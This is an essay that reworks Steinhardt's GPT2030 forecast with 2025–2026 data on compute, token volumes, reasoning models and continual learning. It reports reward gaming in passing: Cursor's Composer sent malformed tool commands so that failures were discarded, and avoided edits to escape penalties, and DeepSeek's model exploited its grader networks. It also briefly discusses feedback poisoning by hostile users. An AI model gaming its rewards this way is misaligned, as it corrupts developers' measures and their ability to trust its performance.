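### Forecasts that came out higher

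Other forecasters had estimated larger numbers of copies using a different method. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the computation needed for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, partly from the computing power of the human brain. Drawing on Cotra's work, Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that the computing power used to train a human-level model would be enough to run 100 million copies for a year each.

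Karnofsky's figure assumes a training run of 10³⁰ FLOPs, 100 times Steinhardt's. Since the overhang grows as the square root of training compute, Steinhardt's method would give 18 million years for a run that large, and Karnofsky's figure is still more than five times higher. Steinhardt guessed that Cotra's and Davidson's estimates were higher than his mainly because they treated the shortage of text differently. That can explain only part of the gap with Karnofsky, because allowing for scarce data lowers Steinhardt's total by less than half. Some of the rest may arise because Karnofsky estimated the compute needed to run a copy from the brain instead of the Chinchilla law.

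Cotra and Davidson mainly wanted to predict when AGI would arrive. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, John Crox compared their inputs in 2025 with measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Cotra and Davidson were close on the growth of spending and the falling price of computation, but they left out the lengthening of training runs. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, the gains from using each FLOP better, which they put at 30% a year but was about 200%. Overall, they expected effective computation to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7.

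Cotra based the 30% figure mostly on a study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, which found that the computation needed to match the 2012 model had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers cannot directly optimise something that nobody has built yet, but acknowledged that she had researched this input the least. Later research found the opposite, with much faster gains at the frontier than on easy tasks that had already received a lot of work. Replacing the original numbers with Epoch AI's moves the AGI date in Davidson's model from 2043 to 2030.

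Steinhardt's estimate of 1.8 million years mostly avoids this mistake, because it counts the FLOPs performed without adjusting for more efficient algorithms. Faster algorithmic progress changes which model is being copied. It could also produce a model with GPT2030's abilities before anyone has done a 10²⁸ FLOP training run, and that model's overhang might be smaller than the one Steinhardt forecast.

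### The training runs of 2025 and after

His estimate for computation itself has held up well and, if anything, is low. It implies growth of about 2.8 times a year from GPT-3, which puts the largest training run at around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in mid-2025 and 2.5 × 10²⁶ by December 2026. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ in 2025. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives Epoch AI's measured growth as 3.6 times a year.

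Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the computation of the largest in 2025. Starting from 10²⁶, that gives 10²⁹, which is ten times Steinhardt's figure and about twice Besiroglu and colleagues' central one. Such a training run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need gigawatts of electricity, close to the average demand of a very large city. Epoch AI also expects data to be a challenge that synthetic text and other media should overcome. The overhang grows with the square root of training computation, so ten times the computation would raise it only about threefold, to 5.7 million years, which is still within Steinhardt's range.

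Model size has departed much further from his assumptions. By the Chinchilla law, GPT2030 would have about eight trillion weights and use all of them for every token. Developers now build sparse models, which divide many of their weights into groups and use only a few groups for each token. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, uses between 50 and 300 billion weights per token, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. A copy of GPT-5 may therefore need no more compute per token than GPT-3 did five years earlier.

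The compute used in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run could instead run a model as compute-intensive as GPT-5 for 630,000 to 3.8 million years of work. The low end is above the roughly 480,000 years that steady growth toward the forecast would give for December 2026, and the high end is about twice the forecast's median for 2030. The range combines separate estimates of training compute and running compute. The model produced by the run that passed 10²⁶ FLOP may take more compute to run than GPT-5, which would lower the range.

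One reason to expect this is that a company that will answer billions of messages a day saves money by making its model cheaper to run, even if training it then takes more data. The Chinchilla law minimises training compute and does not account for the compute used to run the model.

### Fleets for serving users

Steinhardt counted the chips that trained the model because in 2023 they were a reasonable guide to how many its owner would have. By late 2025, serving customers required a large amount of separate hardware. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had chips of all kinds equivalent to 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, and that 44% of this capacity, or about 480,000 H100 equivalents, was running models for users.

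Epoch AI estimated that these chips together perform about 10²⁵ FLOPs a day when running models, assuming they achieve only 5% to 30% of their peak arithmetic rate. At that rate, the fleet could do as much arithmetic as a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in ten days, compared with 2.4 months or 1.2 years in Steinhardt's examples. The time is shorter partly because the estimate uses low-precision numbers, which chips process faster.

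Epoch AI made two estimates of the fleet's daily tokens. The first divides the fleet's daily FLOPs by the FLOPs GPT-5 uses per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second assumes 4,000 tokens for each of about four billion daily ChatGPT messages and adds 25% for developer use, which gives 20 trillion. The combined median is 19 trillion tokens a day.

OpenAI's models produced 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. A person thinking nonstop would produce 720,000 tokens a day, so this equals the output of 26 million people. At that rate, OpenAI's models produced as many tokens every 25 days as GPT2030 would in its projected 1.8 million years of work.

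Steinhardt had also estimated the number of copies from demand, and the same data show why that estimate was low. ChatGPT had 13 million daily users in January 2023, and he assumed each used a few minutes' worth of text a day, for a total of about 50,000 person-days of thought. Twenty times as much use would bring the total to a million. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT messages alone come to 22 million person-days. A single 4,000-token message is eight minutes of thought at human speed, more than he had assumed for a user's whole day.

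Tokens are a poor measure of work, though. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives models software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, while an hour of thought at human speed is only 30,000. Adjusting for this difference reduces the estimate for the 2025 fleet from 26 million people to roughly 800,000 to eight million.

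Epoch AI combined the two ways of counting and estimated seven million "digital workers" on eight-hour days, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. That equals about 2.3 million people working around the clock, somewhat more than the 1.5 million copies Steinhardt expected for GPT2030. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do. It also depends heavily on the method, since dividing the same fleet's computing power by a common estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, gives only about 100,000 workers.

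### Token volumes in 2026

Companies and journalists now publish token counts, which make it possible to estimate the number of copies with less guesswork about chips. In October 2025, Google's *Q3 earnings call* reported over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, more than 20 times the figure a year earlier. A person thinking nonstop would produce 21.6 million tokens a month, so Google's total would match about 60 million such people.

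Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that Google's developer API alone was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026. That is about 1.4 quadrillion a month, and the rate had risen 40% in three months. Hale (2026), in *Today, the token economy is emerging*, put China's use at 140 trillion tokens a day after a thousandfold increase. Amir (2026), in *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate*, reported an estimate of five billion tokens a second worldwide.

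These totals may include tokens that models read as well as tokens they write. An agent that takes 100 steps, writes 500 tokens at each, and rereads all its earlier output every time writes 50,000 tokens and reads about 2.5 million, nearly 50 times as many. Reading uses chips, so it belongs in a count of computing effort, but counting reread tokens as thought would overstate how much new thinking the models did. The table gives each total twice, once as if models had written every token and once as if they had written one in ten, which is an illustrative share rather than a measured one.

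| Volume | Tokens a day | People thinking nonstop, if all written | If one in ten written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products, October 2025 | 43 trillion | 60 million | 6 million |
| Google's API, October 2026 | 46 trillion | 64 million | 6.4 million |
| China, July 2026 | 140 trillion | 194 million | 19 million |
| World, November 2026 | 432 trillion | 600 million | 60 million |

Google's API traffic would equal fewer than Steinhardt's 1.5 million copies only if models wrote fewer than one in 43 of the tokens. That is possible for heavy agent use, as in the example. Worldwide traffic would equal fewer than 1.5 million copies only if models wrote fewer than one token in 400.

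The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* gives another reason for caution, because token totals mostly reflect computing effort and had been growing faster than actual use. The totals also combine the output of many models of different sizes, while GPT2030 is a single state-of-the-art model in 2030. A small model's summary of a web page adds as much to the total as a frontier model's proof of the same length.

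An owner also could not put a whole fleet on one problem without cutting off its customers. The largest teams of agents are much smaller than the fleets. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for a mathematical proof it published in September 2026, somewhat fewer than the 14,400 copies that GPT2030's owner could run at 125 times human speed.

Token volumes are still rising quickly. Amir reported a projection of 317 billion tokens a second by 2030, 63 times the current rate. If models wrote a tenth of those tokens, their output would match that of 3.8 billion people thinking nonstop.

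## How reasoning models changed the arithmetic

The forecast converts tokens into human thought at a fixed rate, which works only if a model needs about as many tokens for a problem as a person would. This simplification was tolerable in 2023, when models could write a few thousand tokens of reasoning before they got stuck and Steinhardt expected new abilities to come mainly from larger training runs.

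In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's score on a mathematics exam rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the working, so they could not see most of the tokens used to produce an answer.

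### How a reasoning model learns

OpenAI's announcement gave few details of the method. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-V3, published a full account of its own in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. Training on one question goes like this:

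1. The model writes 16 separate answers, each with its working first.
2. A program scores them. A correct final answer earns a reward, and so does putting the working between the required markers. The content of the working earns nothing.
3. The software compares each answer with the rest of its group, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation.
4. The software adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average answers become more likely and the tokens in below-average answers less likely. It also limits how far the model can drift in one go.

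If four of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 use the right markers, each correct answer scores 1.7 in the third step and each wrong one scores −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every answer equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, so developers still begin with ordinary text prediction.

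DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, and the model produced about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on AIME, a hard American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried alternatives. Late in the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and both answer length and accuracy jumped.

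The resulting model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released version, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and later added rewards for being helpful and harmless. No program can check those qualities, so other neural networks graded them. DeepSeek used these graders only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit them when they were used for longer. Reinforcement learning is thus strongest on tasks with a clear, automatic measure of success, which is where Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to be strongest.

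Researchers disagree about whether this training creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Some have found that the original model does as well as the trained one if it gets enough attempts at each question. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to both views, using small models trained on chess games and then on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen. Accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, but in the larger models the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed barely changed.

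### Spending more on each answer

Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. The simplest way to spend more of it is to let the model write a longer chain. Another is to collect many attempts and select one. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring program picked from 1,000. (GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, averaged 12%.)

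When a model generates many attempts at a problem, choosing among them is often the hard part. A version of o1 scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. It would have scored 156 if the 50 had been chosen at random from its attempts. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, and needed no selection method because the contest's own tests showed which submissions worked.

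A developer can also run a team of agents that work on different parts of a problem and build on each other's results, as OpenAI did with the 10,000 agents behind its September 2026 proof. Such a team also uses the other two methods, since each agent reasons at length and many can try rival approaches.

The best recent measurements of longer chains and repeated attempts come from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports results for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five difficult tests, with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and when a run exceeded a model's context window, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The last column of the table divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in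 the token budget.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
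| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

These are averages over models that differed a lot, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The TerminalBench rate is an extrapolation from a budget increase of about a third, although all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. Even where the gains are large, the number of tokens needed for further gains rises quickly. If the FrontierMath trend continued, the next 12 points would take 100 million tokens per attempt.

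The assumption that a model gets stuck after a few thousand tokens no longer holds. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving with larger token budgets. Most of the progress between generations came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Newer models also used fewer tokens on some tests, but that improvement was less even.

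The same data bear on whether many copies can substitute for one long effort. McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed number of tokens among ten independent attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it raised the score by only about three points, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one. For problems like FrontierMath's, a million copies are less useful than the forecast's totals suggest, and the speed of a single copy matters more.

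### Tokens per task

Suppose a model writes 50,000 tokens of hidden reasoning on one question. At 53 tokens a second, roughly the standard speed of OpenAI's leading models in 2026, that takes about 16 minutes. Under the forecast's conversion, those tokens count as 100 minutes of human thought, although an expert might find the answer in five minutes or not at all.

The example is realistic. On its index of difficult tests, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting took 19 minutes per task at 45 tokens a second, long enough to write about 52,000 tokens. One setting lower, it took half as long and scored 55 instead of 57. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index but averaged 45 minutes a task. The model wrote 275 million tokens over the whole index, almost four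 times the median for competing models. O'Shei concludes that it suits overnight work better than conversation.

Users can change how many tokens a model uses for the same task by changing its reasoning setting. In Simon Willison's *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, GPT-6 Astra drew a picture from the same short prompt at each setting, using 1,906 tokens at the lowest and 12,638 at the highest. In the forecast's units, that range runs from just under four minutes of human thought to 25.

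Better models sometimes use fewer tokens per task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that both scored about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed around 43 million tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about five million. OpenAI also estimated from simulations that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes on a typical computer-use task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra scores higher. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as Sol's, but Astra used so few that it matched Claude Fable 5.1 on coding at about 60% of the cost per task.

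Companies can also cut reasoning to save money. In November 2026, micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) compared models on the same real jobs. GPT-6 Astra had reasoned about as much as its competitors, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reasoned far less. The blog's explanation, that OpenAI tuned the model to reduce costs, is a guess, but it fits the data. A company's token volume could therefore change because its models are doing more or less work, or only because they are using more or fewer tokens for the same work.

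### The forecast's numbers, reworked

A task of known length gives a better measure of speed. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. A model that writes 53 tokens a second would need between 31 minutes and just over five hours to produce that many. This model runs at 6.4 times human speed by the forecast's measure, but on this task it would be between twice as fast as the person and five times slower.

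At GPT-5's rate of token use, the same correction would reduce the forecast's 1.8 million years of work to between 54,000 and 540,000 years. Most of that span is below 400,000 years, the low end of Steinhardt's range.

But a 2025 model's token use is a poor guide to 2030. In the FrontierMath comparison, token use fell 8.6-fold in eight months. If it fell by the same factor on hour-long software tasks, they would take between 12,000 and 116,000 tokens, and the forecast's 30,000 tokens for an hour of human thought would be a reasonable estimate again. However, the tasks that models have only just learned to do tend to need the longest reasoning chains. His estimate may therefore be about right for work that models have been doing for a year or so, but much too low for work at the edge of their ability.

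Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this edge will stay expensive. In October 2025 he compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the model Anthropic had probably built it from. The reasoning model scored 34 points higher on hard competition mathematics. Six of those points came from reasoning better at the same length, and 28 came from reasoning up to 30 times as long, which adds to the cost of every answer. Ord also estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

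Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks need longer outputs but doubts that they will stay expensive, because the price of reaching a given level of ability has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year. It also puts little weight on the 10,000 figure, because the charts have no numbers on their compute axes and a newer training algorithm more than doubled the rate of improvement in another study. Epoch AI's argument about cost is the stronger one for any fixed task, but Ord's point still applies to an owner who wants a million copies working on the hardest problems available, which is the situation the forecast describes.

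Reasoning models have also changed how developers use their training compute. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, OpenAI increased text-prediction training by a factor of a million, and then progress in scaling it up slowed, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from reinforcement learning and other training done after text prediction. The coding company Cursor went further and used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on training the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

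Some experimental evidence supports this shift. For the smallest chess model that Shen and colleagues examined in this way, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With a small budget, it was better to improve the starting model first.

Steinhardt's formula does not account for how this affects the training overhang. Under his assumptions, ten times the training compute yields only about three times the overhang, because the model grows too. If a developer keeps the model the same size and spends the extra compute on reinforcement learning, the compute per token stays the same and the overhang grows tenfold. His optimistic case for data, in which models write their own training text, resembles this kind of training, but he treated it as a remedy for a shortage of text.

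Reinforcement learning also makes a developer's training chips a better guide to how many copies of a model it can run. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers, as serving users does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5% to 20% of their peak rate during reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% during text-prediction training. A developer should therefore lose less efficiency when it moves chips to serving users from reinforcement learning than from text prediction.

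So the same training compute may produce more tokens than Steinhardt expected, but each task may also use more of them. Which effect is larger for a 2030 model depends mostly on how quickly tokens per task keep falling.

### Can transformers learn algorithms?

Soon after the forecast came out, a researcher who posts as xuan objected to it on Twitter. Xuan accepted that models would get faster, that their owners would run many copies and that training would include new kinds of data, but did not believe they would become superhuman at tasks like mathematics or coding. The forecast seemed to assume that scaling would keep working, which xuan thought implausible given what researchers already knew about the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models.

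Xuan cited three lines of research. In one, transformers seemed unable to learn some basic kinds of rule-governed text, including some with nested structure, such as matched brackets. *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper, found that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching fragments of them to patterns from training. Another paper found similar shortcuts on problems where the correct method was recursive, meaning that it solves a problem by first solving smaller versions of it in the same way.

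The more general argument behind these findings is that a large enough model can fit any set of examples with special-case rules that give the same answers on those examples as the true algorithm. More data and compute do not force the model to switch to the algorithm. Xuan allowed for exceptions, such as supervising the model's individual steps very closely, but thought this would require knowing enough of the algorithm to program it directly.

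Theory supports part of this. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in one forward pass it can do only a fixed number of rounds of parallel work, however long the problem is. If someone swaps five labelled cups around a thousand times, for example, finding their final order normally requires following the swaps in sequence. If some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, no transformer that answers immediately can reliably find the final order for every length of sequence, whatever its weights.

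If the model may write down the order after each swap, the difficulty disappears. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how much this helps depending on how many intermediate steps the model writes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these and later results.

| Steps of working, for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
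|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a fixed number of parallel rounds can solve |
| Proportional to log n | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to n | Anything that needs a fixed amount of memory and one pass through the input, such as the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

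In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves back and forth along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer has no tape, so it writes a token to record each step, and these tokens serve as the memory that a single forward pass lacks. To find which symbol the machine is reading, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what the machine wrote.

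One reply to xuan similarly argued that proofs of hard limits did not reflect how people actually use transformers. But theorems showing that transformers can compute something establish only that suitable weights exist. Xuan was asking whether training would find those weights, and had already noted that some transformers can in principle compute anything. Kolaitis and Sengupta still list connecting such theorems to real trained models as a central challenge for the field.

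Steinhardt's other defenders expected the methods to change. One pointed out that large language models need not be transformers and that seven years was a long time to find something better. Another argued that every GPT release had included algorithmic improvements and that more would follow, perhaps with ideas borrowed from the brain. Xuan answered that a forecast that relies on new algorithms should make this clear. That was a fair criticism of the compute estimates, which have no term for such advances. But in his section on mathematics, Steinhardt did list better chains of thought among the easy improvements still available.

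The defenders were right about the outcome. Algorithmic advances arrived within about 18 months, and by 2026 AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and settled open research questions. The advances came from changes in training and in how much working models do before answering, rather than from the new architecture the defenders had suggested, and nearly all large language models are still transformers.

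Xuan was right that a model answering in one step faces limits, and that the next large gains would need more than scaling up text prediction. Xuan's conclusion about superhuman ability was wrong. The idea that only close supervision of each step could help was also wrong, because DeepSeek's program checked only the format and the final answer. This kind of reward discourages shortcuts that give wrong answers on hard questions, but not those that happen to give right ones. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning also strengthened some wrong moves on the hardest puzzles.

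## Learning shared between copies

Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to keep learning after its release, much faster than any person, because its copies would pool what they learned. He credits the argument to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

Copies of a model have identical weights, so a change that improves one copy improves all of them. Suppose a million copies each talk with a different user. Each copy computes changes to its weights based on its conversation and sends them to a central server. The server averages the changes, and every copy applies the result, gaining some of the benefit of all million conversations. People can pass on a skill such as engine repair only by explaining, demonstrating and correcting, which takes months. Steinhardt thought shared learning might be among the most important advantages of models, since they could quickly pick up any skill they lacked.

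### Where 2,500 years a day comes from

A million copies running at human speed for a day gain a million days of experience, or about 2,740 years, which Steinhardt rounds down to 2,500. He estimated that there would be enough hardware to run 1.5 million copies, which would gain 4,100 years of experience a day. He also estimated that there would be enough demand for a million copies if a service had 20 times as many users as ChatGPT had in January 2023, or around 250 million a day. He thought that plausible because Facebook already had two billion daily users.

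Language models were used as widely as the forecast assumed well before 2030. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT produced 22 million person-days of output a day in 2025, which is 60,000 person-years, or 24 times the forecast. But the model wrote that text, and much of it may be reasoning that no user saw. A model could learn from a conversation mostly through what the user types and how the user reacts, and people write far less than models do.

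### The critical batch size

Pooling helps only if a model can learn nearly as much from a million conversations processed together as from the same million processed one after another. In training, each example gives a very noisy estimate of the direction in which the weights should move. Averaging over a batch reduces the noise, so doubling a small batch makes each update almost twice as useful. Once the average is close to the true direction, further examples add little. The critical batch size is roughly the size at which this happens.

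Steinhardt relied here on 2018 work by McCandlish and colleagues, who described the trade-off with a pair of formulas. If B is the batch size and B* the critical batch size, reaching a given level of performance takes

- updates: S × (1 + B*/B)
- examples: E × (1 + B/B*)

where S is the smallest possible number of updates and E the smallest possible number of examples. With batches a tenth of the critical size, training uses only 10% more examples than the minimum. At the critical size it uses twice the minimum. At ten times the critical size it uses 11 times the minimum, and in return the number of updates falls by a little less than half.

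Steinhardt's claim that parallel learning wastes little is sound. Training batches of millions of tokens are routine, as he points out, and a million copies could spread a day's experience over many updates. At human speed they would write 720 billion tokens a day, enough for 180,000 batches of four million tokens each.

The critical batch size is roughly the noise in single examples divided by the strength of the signal they share. Poor feedback raises it, so a developer can pool more conversations without waste when the model learns less from each one. A large critical batch size therefore does not imply that there is much to learn.

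Many conversations also repeat the same lessons. In a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued that the first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. One commenter thought research was different because even the billionth copy of a researcher would run into something new.

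An early reader of Steinhardt's forecast accepted that the model might learn a great deal from users' questions but doubted that "human-equivalent years" gave a useful sense of how much. The reader argued that a person who studies for years looks for gaps in what they know, follows a subject in depth, writes about it, argues with other people, and later connects things that had seemed unrelated. A model that learns from users' questions does none of this, because the users choose the questions. They also tend to ask about things they expect the model to do well, so it gets the least practice where it is weakest.

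The complaint is right, and DeepSeek's training run shows how far off the unit can be. If the model's 5.3 million answers averaged 10,000 tokens (an illustrative length), the model needed about 200 years of thought at human speed to become good at high-school competition mathematics. A talented teenager can make the same progress in a few years. The figure of 2,500 years a day is best read as a volume of text to learn from.

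### What happens after release

In early 2026, none of the leading general-purpose models learned from its users in the way Steinhardt described. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a frontier model's weights are frozen once it is deployed, and telling the model it did a good job does not change them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual cycle, in which a developer collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it, and then releases it. S&P Global (2026) found that most generative AI systems in use do not update their weights while running, although many people believe they do.

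The closest thing to Hinton's scheme is a coding model. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor retrains its Composer model on its customers' work as often as every five hours. Each cycle goes as follows:

1. The current version serves users, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
2. Software turns users' reactions into rewards.
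3. Cursor calculates from the rewards how to adjust all the weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of automatic tests, including Cursor's own coding benchmark.
5. If it has not become noticeably worse at anything, Cursor releases it to users.

The short cycle matters because the training works best on conversations produced by the version being trained. In a comparison on live users, the method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the customer's code. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

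A billion tokens is 3.8 years of thought at human speed. If Cursor used five billion tokens in each cycle, Composer would get about 90 years of experience a day, not far below the 125 years that Steinhardt guessed for GPT-4. A programmer with even one year of close feedback from colleagues would probably improve by more than 2%. The comparison is rough, because Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of cycles behind the gains, and Composer had already trained extensively on simulated tasks. Still, it suggests that a model learns much less from a year of experience than a person does.

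Composer 2.5 rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, but the published gains from learning on live users are for the older Composer 1.5.

### Why updating a deployed model is hard

A neural network stores its knowledge across the same weights, so training on something new tends to overwrite what was there before. Researchers first observed this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models suffer more from it. Developers can reduce it by mixing old data with the new, or by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. The second technique, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), works for small adjustments but not for large changes in skill. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in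 Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

Feedback from users is also weak. Cursor can see whether a customer keeps the code, which is an unusually good signal, but Jackson and colleagues still found it noisy enough to need large batches. Composer also found ways to game it. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer sent a malformed command to a tool, and Composer learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor fixed both problems, the second after monitoring showed that Composer was making steadily fewer edits. Feedback will become rarer as agents take on longer jobs,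 although users give clearer feedback when they judge a finished job than when they react to a single edit.

Privacy limits what a developer can share. Conversations contain medical details, passwords and company code, and language models sometimes memorise rare passages of their training text and repeat them. A developer that trains on one customer's conversations and sends the update to every copy could expose them to another customer. Removing one conversation from a set of weights is also much harder than deleting a record from a database. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for individual organisations, which would reduce the risk of exposing one customer's data to another but give up some of the benefit of pooling.

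Some users would deliberately teach the model bad things. Transformer notes that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, hostile users could easily make a model racist. Averaging dilutes one person's influence, but it protects less against a group that repeats the same false lesson from thousands of accounts. That lesson would spread to every copy as quickly as a useful skill would.

A changed model needs new safety tests. Safety institutes now test a fixed set of weights, and their results apply until the developer releases a new set. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that a model that learns while serving users can drift from the version that passed. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for such models. Cursor's automatic tests fit into its five-hour update cycle, but an outside evaluator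 would have to examine almost five new versions a day.

### What developers do instead

Learning passes between copies today, mostly through new releases. Every copy of a new version has whatever its training added, and developers don't have to train each version from scratch. Cursor says it built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same version of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom argues that adding customers' successful coding sessions to the training of a new model every month would still not be continual learning, because a user who corrected the model on Monday would have to correct it again on Tuesday.

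Reinforcement learning in simulated tasks is the most direct use of Hinton's argument. Many copies attempt tasks in parallel, and the developer combines the resulting changes into one set of weights. But the experience comes from practice exercises that someone has to build. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that make environments for practising tasks such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel takes the size of this industry as a sign that models cannot yet learn on the job, since people do not need to rehearse every program they might use. Simulations also leave out the part of the real setting that is hardest to reproduce. Jackson and colleagues found it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer.

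Models also learn within a conversation. A model uses the examples and corrections a user gives it for as long as they remain in its context, the text it can take into account at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold two million tokens, which is about 25 novels but only 67 hours of thought at human speed. The model loses everything in its context when the conversation ends.

The model or the software around it writes notes to carry information into the next conversation. Claude's memory of a user is a separate database that the model reads like an attached document. A skill file holds a procedure, such as how to run a company's tests, and an agent loads it when a task needs it. One copy can write the file and every other copy can use it minutes later, without any training. People can read, correct and delete these files, which avoids many of the problems with changing weights.

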